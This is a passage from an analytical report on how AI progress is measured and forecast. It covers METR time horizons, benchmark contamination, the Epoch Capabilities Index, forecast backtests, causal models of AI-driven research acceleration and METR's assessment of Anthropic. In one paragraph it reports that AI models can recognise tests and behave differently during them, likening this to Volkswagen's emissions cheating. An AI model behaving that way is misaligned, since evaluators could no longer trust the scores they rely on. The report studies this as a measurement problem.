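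The fitted curve is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Yet both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. The new estimates differ most from METR's for six systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

For the strongest systems, all three models give nearly the same results, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Unexpectedly, the rescaled abilities from their second model matched METR's chart almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

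Their study weakens forecasts more than it weakens the historical record. Nobody has drawn the curve for tasks much longer than 30 hours. A modest improvement in AI could lengthen horizons enormously if the curve is flat between a day and a week, but would barely lengthen them if it is steep there. Anyone who extends METR's line to a horizon of a month assumes that neither will happen.

### Whether the tasks stand for anything else

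A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that people take it to measure. Nguyen and Fithian list five questions that bear on this for time horizons:

1. Do the tasks represent real work?
2. Is one number for each system and one for each task enough to describe how they interact?
3. Does human time have the same objective meaning for every task, and have evaluators measured it well?
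4. Does human time predict whether an AI system will succeed?
5. Do equal differences in horizon represent equal differences in ability?

They assumed the answer to the first three was yes and investigated only the other two. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts AI success well overall, but weakly in the flat region. METR found little correlation between the two in video understanding, and Nguyen and Fithian cite an April 2026 study, based on thousands of evaluations by workers, that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a one-day horizon in software has any counterpart in law or medicine.

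### What the public record can connect

Forecasters would like to explain what causes AI progress as well as extrapolate it. To explain it, they need models with both a known input and a known result. In Costa's sample of 62 systems, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both. METR had measured none of the 35 open models, which anyone can download, though all of them had compute estimates. It had measured 26 closed models, but 19 of those had no public compute estimate.

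A forecaster can draw a line through seven points, but can't tell from them whether more computing power or better algorithms lengthened the horizons, because both changed over the same period. The points also come from a narrow stretch of time, so they are a poor guide to models from other years. Forecasters plot horizons against calendar dates, which works while computing power, algorithms and spending keep growing as they have. If a chip shortage halved the growth of training compute, the line would still give the same date for a given horizon, because compute is not one of its variables.

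The sample also depends heavily on METR, which supplies 52 of the 71 substantive results (73.2%). These seem to be two figures, the 50% and 80% horizons, for each of 26 models, and METR calculates both from the same attempts. A forecaster who treated the 52 results as independent evidence would be far too confident. If METR's tasks happen to suit the newest models, every result for those models errs in the same direction, and averaging more of them doesn't remove the error.

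Costa measures how much the results depend on a few sources by squaring each source's share of the results and adding the squares. The sum is 0.542, equivalent to having 1.85 sources of equal size. Only six of the 71 results came from peer-reviewed publications.

In Issues in Science and Technology, Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco use the Hubble Space Telescope to illustrate the danger. The instruments used to test its main mirror before the 1990 launch were out of adjustment and wrongly indicated that the mirror had the right shape. Nobody had made an effective independent check, so the telescope sent back blurred pictures. Costa doesn't accuse METR of a comparable mistake, and credits its openness about its methods with making the audit possible.

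The audit relies on a selective sample and covers only public evidence. Developers may hold most of the missing figures, which would help their own forecasters but not others.

### Training towards the tests

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that people who know how they will be assessed start working towards the measure instead of its purpose. Gasser and his co-authors think AI is especially prone to this. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 that parts of several standard benchmarks had got into the training data, and Meta's report on Llama 2 described similar contamination. A model may then score highly only because it has seen the questions before.

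Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training models on them, but not from training on similar tasks. Gasser and his co-authors compare the result with the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and made cars run more cleanly during them. AI models can also sometimes recognise a test, and may come to behave differently during one without anyone intending it.

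Their larger argument is that the AI industry's incentives also shape how its progress is measured. Competition between developers influences which benchmarks become famous, since developers have good reason to publicise the ones they do well on. Even honest evaluators and developers tend to prefer the same tasks, because a task that a computer can score is easy to use in both testing and training. Progress will therefore probably be fastest where it is easiest to measure.

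The effect on a forecast depends on whether the distortion grows. A constant inflation of horizons would leave the doubling time unchanged, but if training towards the tests inflated them by more each year, the trend would be too steep and the forecast dates too early. Goodhart's observation doesn't show which of these is happening, and the essay doesn't estimate the size of the distortion. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on public mathematics tests but not on a private programming test. That gap gives some idea of how large the distortion could be, though part of it may reflect a real difference between the two subjects.

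Gasser and his co-authors want every major evaluation framework to expire on a set date unless someone shows that it still works. They also want several evaluators with different incentives and regular checks of whether scores still correspond to what happens in actual use. They argue that replacing a test that no longer works with a harder one is necessary, but that this helps only until developers adapt to the new test.

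### Checkable tasks and open-ended work

Many forecasts of very rapid progress depend on AI automating AI research, and much of that work is hard to score. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) object in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that most evaluations of AI's ability to improve itself use tasks with easily verifiable answers. They see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones.

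Their evidence includes a test in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were weaker than people on tasks that call for judgment. If the gap is widening, a forecaster who uses time horizons to date the automation of research will predict it too early, and the error will grow every year.

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that this argument confuses AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that these tasks differ from checkable ones only by degree. In Todd's view, the usual training methods still work on them but take longer, and skills learned on checkable tasks carry over. One of Todd's examples is a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual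 arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

The two positions are closer than they look, because a constant delay can produce a growing gap. Suppose that horizons double every four months on both kinds of task and that open-ended work is two years, or six doublings, behind. When the horizon is 32 hours on checkable tasks, it is 30 minutes on open-ended ones. A year later, the figures are 256 hours and four hours. The gap has grown from about 32 hours to 252, while the delay is still two years. A forecaster could correct for this delay by adding two years to the date forecast for checkable tasks, but a lengthening delay would be much harder to correct for.

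To tell the two apart, researchers have to repeat the same open-ended test on successive generations of models. One round of rejected papers shows how good agents were at the time, not how fast they were improving. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with better models, so they may eventually be able to measure the trend. Sceptics can still answer Todd that any task orderly enough to become a benchmark is no longer very open-ended. But that objection would rule out all evidence of progress on open-ended work, including evidence that it is slow.

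### The capability index as a reply

The most developed answer to the sceptics is to combine many tests, so that no single one determines the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method resembles item response theory, which lets examiners compare pupils who have answered different questions, as long as other pupils have tried both sets.

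Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as if it were one large question. They assume that a model's score is a logistic function of its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the score is 50%. Rearranging the formula gives ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D), so a score shows how far the model's capability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty.

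In an example with three models and two benchmarks, the old model has a score only on the easy benchmark, the new model only on the hard one, and the middle model on both. The example sets the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability if the hard test's slope is 1 | Capability if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken | 0 | 0 |
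| Middle | 90% | 20% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| New | not taken | 60% | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The old model's score of 50% on the easy test gives it a capability of 0. The middle model's 90% on the same test gives it a capability of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. Its 20% on the hard test gives ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.4, so with a slope of 1 the hard test's difficulty is 1.4 above the model's capability, at 3.6. The new model's 60% on the hard test puts its capability 0.4 above that difficulty, at 4.0. The old and new models are now on the same scale, although they never took the same test. Without the middle model, any distance between them would have fitted the scores.

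One shared model is enough only if the slopes are known. With a slope of 2, the hard test's difficulty would be 2.9 and the new model's capability 3.1, and these values would fit the four scores equally well. To determine the slopes, a second model of different ability has to take both tests. If the old model took the hard test, its predicted score would be 2.7% with a slope of 1 and 0.3% with a slope of 2. On a test of 100 questions, that is the difference between about three right answers and none, which could easily be luck. The shared models therefore need scores well away from 0% and 100% on both tests.

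Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, just under a fifth of what they would have had if every model had taken every benchmark. To get enough overlap, they included only models with results on at least four benchmarks. They also had to fix the scale, because the predicted scores stay the same if you add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. They set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

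### Which objections the index answers

The index still works when benchmarks saturate, as long as harder benchmarks overlap with the ones they replace. It also reduces dependence on any one programme, because its data come from Epoch AI's own tests and many outside sources. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number explains 81% of the variation on average, so a model's results on different tests have much in common.

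The index also agrees fairly well with METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models METR had measured to fit a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. This makes it less likely that METR's trend is a peculiarity of its own tasks. But both measures consist largely of tasks with checkable answers, so they could agree and still be wrong about open-ended work.

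The method also partly makes up for the missing compute figures, because it can score open models that METR never tested. Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the training method stayed the same while the amount of compute varied. They fitted the equation C = k · ln(F) + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. The most capable models gained 0.55 a year from all sources, so a tenfold increase in compute is equivalent to about eight and a half months of progress.

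The same equation gives an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The public record again proved weak, as k varied from 0.12 to 0.20 between the families and estimates of the yearly reduction ranged from none to fiftyfold. The two ends of that range lead to very different forecasts of how much a slowdown in chip production would delay AI.

The scale's units may still not be equal. Going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 counts as one unit, and so does going from 73% to 88%, because the formula uses a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve would space the models differently while keeping them in much the same order. The scores of the most capable models have risen along a roughly straight line over time, although the method uses no dates. This is some evidence that the scale is sensible, but it is weaker than it looks because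 people design new benchmarks to be slightly too hard for current models, so the difficulty of the tests tends to rise along with the models' ability.

A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. If Epoch AI added several programming benchmarks, Claude's index would rise even if the models stayed the same. Even splitting one benchmark into two equal halves would double its weight. Ho and colleagues also think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well yet.

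Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could detect a sudden acceleration, which is what forecasters of AI-led research most want to know. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. But when simulated progress was steady, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If a real acceleration occurred in one period out of ten and the method never missed one, only about 23% of its alarms would be genuine. They therefore recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag cases for investigation.

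The index has every fault of the benchmarks in it, including training towards the tests. The objection about incentives also applies, since Google DeepMind funded the research and employs two of the five researchers. They published their code, so an outsider who distrusts the choice of benchmarks or weights can repeat the calculation with others and see how much the choice matters. This is harder to do with METR's tasks, which are mostly private.

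### What better measures would require

Costa doesn't conclude that forecasting AI is impossible. Forecasters should state which version of a test they used, how they linked it to earlier versions, what computing budget the models had and how much their sources depend on each other. They should also decide how they will check past predictions before they see the results. Most of this takes little work, and it would let readers distinguish the data from the extrapolation.

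Other repairs would take more money. Costa recommends a permanent panel of open models that evaluators would rerun whenever a test changed, and estimates that 23 to 31 shared models would be enough to detect a 10% distortion in the two cases examined. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January 2026, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Evaluators could keep running open models they had already downloaded, but they would need funding to rerun the whole panel after each revision. Independent programmes that measured the same models with different tasks would cost even more. The sceptics' objections therefore count against forecasts made with today's measures, but they also give anyone who wants reliable forecasts a reason to fund a larger field.

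## Whether models and forecasts of AI progress have been accurate

Sceptics give good reasons to expect forecasts of AI progress to fail, and enough forecasts have reached their target dates since 2025 to check whether they did. Forecasters extend past trends, build causal models of what drives progress, or ask people for their judgment. Many combine these methods, which makes it harder to tell which one made a forecast accurate or inaccurate.

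Sarma and colleagues reviewed all three in April 2026 and found little basis for judging their reliability. Nobody can score a prediction of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, because it hasn't arrived. Forecasters who do well on short-term, precise questions may do badly on distant, vague ones. They rated specific dates for AGI as a weak signal, and gave their highest rating to growth in training compute, capital investment, and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. But these ratings reflect how consistent and independent a signal is, not how often it has been right. Forecasts can also move together because forecasters know each other and read the same evidence.

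### Extending trends

A backtest checks a forecasting method by using it to predict past results from earlier data. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six ways of predicting benchmark scores, using data from 38 language models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next group's scores, then added that group to the data and predicted the scores of the one after it.

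Each of the six methods starts from either a model's training compute or its release date. Two use this to predict a benchmark score directly. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, then use that to predict the score. The general measure is either the model's Elo rating (calculated from users' choices between pairs of answers) or PC-1, a single number that captures most of the variation across benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

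| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods start from only a model's release date, so forecasters can apply them even to models whose training compute is secret. But some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest gives little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

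Pimpale and colleagues then forecast future scores, using the Elo route because data were available for more models. They predicted that the best combination of model and scaffold would score 87% in January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. In August 2025 the best score was about 75%, according to a comment under tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The forecast therefore looks about six points too high, which is within the typical error of the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that it would be too low, because their data mostly predated models trained to reason at length before answering.

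They also predicted 54% for models in a simple scaffold. The two forecasts differ widely because scores depend heavily on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one. If a forecast doesn't specify the scaffold, the choice of scaffold can therefore shift the result by several times the backtest error.

They also expected AI agents to match the expert baseline on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026, which is this month. Their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They were honest about the uncertainty, but with an interval of nearly eight years, almost no result could have counted against the forecast.

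Ho and colleagues ran a harder backtest on their capability index. They took the trend in the best models' scores up to September 2024 and extended it by a year. They chose that date to be as unfavourable as possible, because the first reasoning models appeared just afterwards. Actual scores were slightly higher than the extended trend predicted, so the trend held fairly well through a real change in training methods.

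Over a longer period, progress did speed up. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores that 17 models set on its index between December 2021 and December 2025. The score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, or roughly 1.9 times as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). The interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve, so progress may have sped up gradually.

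Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration in the same month, April 2024, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. A forecast that extended the earlier trend from that month would have been 0.337 units too low a year later, or about six months of progress at the new rate. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations would also have missed this one, because it only detects increases of at least a doubling and the measured increase was 1.95 times.

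METR's seven-month doubling time has been tested more publicly. The 2025 paper that reported it also suggested that it might have been closer to four months in 2024. The table projects both rates forward from the 50-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

| Model | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 2.3 hours |
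| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 6.0 hours | about 12 hours |
| Best public model, November 2026 | 6.7 hours | 32 hours | 27 hours |

For 21 months out, the seven-month trend predicted a horizon that was too short by a factor of four. It implied that models would reach a 27-hour horizon in January 2028, more than a year later than they did. The four-month trend was much more accurate. However, METR changed its tasks twice during this period, and Kinniment and colleagues measured the last figure on the newest and hardest set, so part of any difference between the rows comes from the change in tasks.

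So METR's paper contained a good forecast and a bad one, and a reader in early 2025 had to choose between a trend based on six years of data and one based on a single year. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) illustrates how hard that choice was. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. When GPT-5's horizon turned out to be little more than two hours, Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than its historical rate, with horizons doubling about every 135 days that year.

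In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because recent progress seemed faster, with a 60% interval of 15 to 40 hours. By March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. It can't quite be scored yet, but METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January median.

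Whether that counts as a success depends on which task set the forecast was about and how much one trusts the estimates of human time. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error in human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The 27-hour estimate could then become 12 or 62 hours, both outside Cotra's interval. Such an error would hardly change the comparison between the seven-month and four-month trends.

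Other trend forecasts are still unresolved. Sarma and colleagues reported that if the faster trend continued, AI agents could carry out week-long projects as early as late 2026 or early 2027. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a 40-hour week in about two months. Ho and colleagues forecast an index score of about 4.4 in October 2028, against 2.65 for GPT-5. As an early check, their formula for converting scores into time horizons implies roughly 40 hours for November 2026, about one and a half times METR's figure of 27 hours.

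### Causal models

Causal models represent the drivers of AI progress separately, to try to anticipate changes that extrapolating a trend would miss. Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020, the most influential early example, estimated how much computing power the human brain uses and projected when developers could afford to train a comparable system. Its median date for transformative AI was around 2050. That forecast can't be checked yet, but computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than the report assumed. Sarma and colleagues cite updated versions that centre on about 2030.

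Newer models add a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used a simple model of this kind to work backwards from that finding to how much more productive researchers would have to be for AI to have caused the speedup.

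The calculation treats overall progress as growth in effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gains

If training compute grows fivefold a year, the middle of the range Sarma and colleagues report, and better algorithms multiply that by six, Ho and colleagues' central estimate, effective compute grows 30-fold a year. To progress twice as fast, a company would need two years' growth in one, or 30 × 30 = 900-fold. If its training compute still grew only fivefold, algorithms would have to supply the remaining 180-fold. Since 180 is about 6 to the power of 2.9, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.9 times as fast. Cotra estimated 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

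Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone doesn't produce algorithmic progress at the same rate. Cotra used a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

research output = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally, so a is one half. If the company's computing power for experiments follows its previous trend, doubling research output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Doubling overall progress therefore requires the equivalent of roughly four to nine times as much research labour.

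Cotra raised the required productivity gain to about tenfold because good ideas get harder to find. Before AI contributed much, companies kept up their rate of progress partly by hiring more people. At a faster rate, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so their productivity has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Making each researcher ten times as productive would help much more than hiring ten times as many, because large teams spend time coordinating. Cotra compares the tenfold gain to a researcher experiencing ten days for each day in the outside world.

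The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If v is the overall speed-up and s is the share of past progress that came from algorithms, the required increase in labour, before allowing for harder ideas, is

labour increase = (1 + (v − 1)/s)^(1/a)

With v = 2 and both s and a at one half, the result is 9. The table changes one number at a time.

| Number changed | Range tried | Required increase in labour |
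|---|---|---|
| Share of past progress from algorithms (s) | two-thirds to one-third | 6 to 16 times |
| Weight of labour in research (a) | 0.7 to 0.3 | 5 to 39 times |
| Overall speed-up (v) | 1.3 to 3 | 3 to 25 times |

The weight given to labour affects the result more than any other modelling assumption. A modest boost could explain the doubling if researchers' ideas matter much more than experiments, but almost no plausible boost could if experiments matter more, and it would then make sense to look for another cause. METR's uncertainty about the speed-up, shown by the range in the last row, has a similarly large effect.

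Cotra chose equal weights for simplicity. A company could estimate the true weight by comparing research teams with similar staff but different computing budgets, but outsiders don't have the records. The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce computing power. If some experiments have to be run no matter how much labour is available, scarce computing power would limit progress in a way the formula doesn't include.

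Cotra noted that Anthropic's staff informally put their own productivity gain at about 12 times, close to the calculated tenfold increase. Their estimate is weaker support for the calculation than it seems. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced software developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. People may still misjudge AI's effect on their speed, even though the tools are far better now.

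The model explains one existing observation, but its forecast has not yet been tested. It forecasts that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within about a year, by late 2027.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published enough dated forecasts to show how a causal model fares against new evidence. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that August. The best score was ten percentage points lower. But by November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought AI R&D acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

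The group's forecasts moved in both directions in between, and they don't all concern the same event. Some are about the superhuman AI researcher and others about the "automated coder", an AI system that an AI company would choose over all its human software engineers.

| Date of revision | Event | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | AGI | Daniel Kokotajlo moves from about 2027 to about 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
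| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier |
| November 10, 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors now expect it in 2027; Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had given even odds of its arrival before 2029 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change partly to new data. They switched to METR's revised task set, on which growth looked faster, and cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also revised his judgment of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, lowering it from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, that revision alone brings the date forward by about six months.

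In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder. They preferred a new method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. This made them somewhat more confident, but their forecast dates hardly changed.

Less than three months later, METR's report surprised Lifland and colleagues. They read it as showing a 1.7-fold acceleration, and even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of one that large by November. The forecast was for only three months ahead and concerned the quantity the model was built to predict, and they treated the miss as a failure that needed explaining. It may still have been chance, and METR's estimate may be too high.

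The group kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which gave its median of February 2027. These futures were very improbable under the original model, so they may combine assumptions that nobody would have chosen deliberately. When the group also required an acceleration of 1.2 times in May 2026, the forecast moved later again.

Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods. One extends the recent improvement in AI systems' research taste, their ability to choose promising experiments, and gives July or September 2027. Another extends the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated and gives late 2027. These methods rely heavily on data about one company from the same few months, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If the data overstate progress at Anthropic, many of the dates will be too early.

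### Expert judgment

Surveys of experts have the longest history of the three methods and a poor reputation. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which the experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked. The results of more recent surveys have shifted abruptly. The date by which AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in one survey to 2047 in a similar one a year later. On Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many people, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under a fairly undemanding definition.

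Most of these revisions were toward faster progress, so the earlier forecasts probably underestimated it. The revisions don't establish that the newer forecasts are right, because a forecaster who overreacts to each impressive release would also keep revising in that direction until progress slowed.

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a pilot survey with more precise questions. They recruited eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten "superforecasters", who were given that title for very accurate predictions on other subjects. The main question was whether AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold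 a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

The experts' median forecast was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked both groups what they would forecast if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether AI systems would reach this level, which evaluators could measure. Success on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would have given them little new information, because many already expected it by 2027.

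The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. METR warned that the sample was small and unrepresentative. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

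The main question is still open, since the last two-year period that could count begins around January 2027. There are signs that the answer could be yes, which would favour the experts, although they too thought it unlikely. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's finding of doubled progress uses a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. That baseline starts at almost exactly the time of the earlier acceleration found by Epoch AI. If both results hold and apply to the same thing, Anthropic is now progressing at about 3.7 times the pace before April 2024, which is above the pilot's threshold.

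That calculation is fragile because it assumes that index points rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, combines an industry-wide figure with one company's, and uses a baseline that covers only part of the period in the question. Even if Epoch AI's figure were exact, METR's range for the recent speed-up would put the result between 2.4 and 5.6. The pace would also have to last two years. The pilot defined effective compute through a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge each model's economic value, so the participants may never agree on who was right unless somebody convenes a similar panel.

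### A record that would settle the dispute

Nearly all the forecasts that have resolved are about benchmark scores or time horizons, and most were for less than two years ahead. Extrapolating simple trends worked fairly well for these when the forecaster used recent data. Of the forecasts that matter most to governments, which are about the automation of research and its effects, only the AI Futures Project's forecast of AI R&D acceleration has resolved, and it performed poorly.

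No single result will decide whether forecasting works. If AI progress speeds up threefold before 2029, that would be moderate evidence for the experts' judgment, because they gave it 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If it doesn't, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.15, because they gave that outcome a probability of 0.92 and the experts gave it 0.80. Researchers would need about 40 to 55 independent questions on which the groups differed this much to get evidence favouring one group by 20 to 1. Questions about AI are rarely independent, since one breakthrough can settle several at once, so the real number would be larger.

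The record should also show whether forecasters judge their own uncertainty well. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals for 50 quantities, about 40 of the results should fall inside them. If the intervals are well judged and the questions are independent, 34 or fewer would fall inside only about 3% of the time. A forecaster with so few results inside the intervals would be overconfident, even if the central estimates were good on average.

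Each question needs a judge other than the forecaster, as well as the test version and computing budget that Costa wants forecasters to state. Cotra's 24-hour forecast is hard to score because METR has changed its tasks since January. Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher are even harder to score, because the definition depends on which staff a company would hypothetically prefer to keep. Forecasters could choose an observable substitute now, such as AI systems matching a company's best team at running a complete research project, from choosing the topic to producing the final result. They should also say what happens to a forecast if companies deliberately slow down. Lifland and colleagues' dates assume that they won't, so a successful agreement on pacing would leave those dates untested.

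Finally, causal models need to forecast better than a simple trend line. Drawing a straight line through the last year or two of time horizons takes almost no effort, and since early 2025 it has been hard to improve on. While computing power and research effort grow steadily, a good causal model and a good trend line will give similar dates, so the success of one is little evidence about the other. Their forecasts will differ when an input changes suddenly, for example because chips run short or AI takes over much more of the research. The most informative record would therefore include forecasts made with both methods a year or more before such a change, including the causal model's prediction of how progress would respond. If causal models were repeatedly closer, across tests run by different organisations, sceptics would lose the main part of their argument. If the straight line did as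 well, or if both missed by years, there would be little reason to build more elaborate models.

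## Whether outside evaluators can get access and stay independent

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts because of an estimate by METR. METR had used Anthropic's unpublished records to conclude that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Outside evaluators, which test a company's models or claims without being part of it, usually need the company's consent to see such records, and the company can set conditions. Anyone who relies on METR's estimate therefore needs to know what METR saw and how free it was to report it.

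### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. A passage Mowshowitz quotes from the report also lists metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

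METR alone decided its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic therefore supplied the scores and METR analysed them. An evaluator in that position can find mistakes in a company's reasoning much more easily than mistakes in its data.

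METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could first use it. Mowshowitz points out that including these models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, they also rule out the idea that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old rate, which someone could argue from the released models alone.

That figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

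The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR settled on "around twice" after weighing the index and evidence it could not publish, but its team was not unanimous.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

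METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration applies to October 2026. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In interviews, one researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so staff left some experiments untried, but with AI they tested far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration AI caused.

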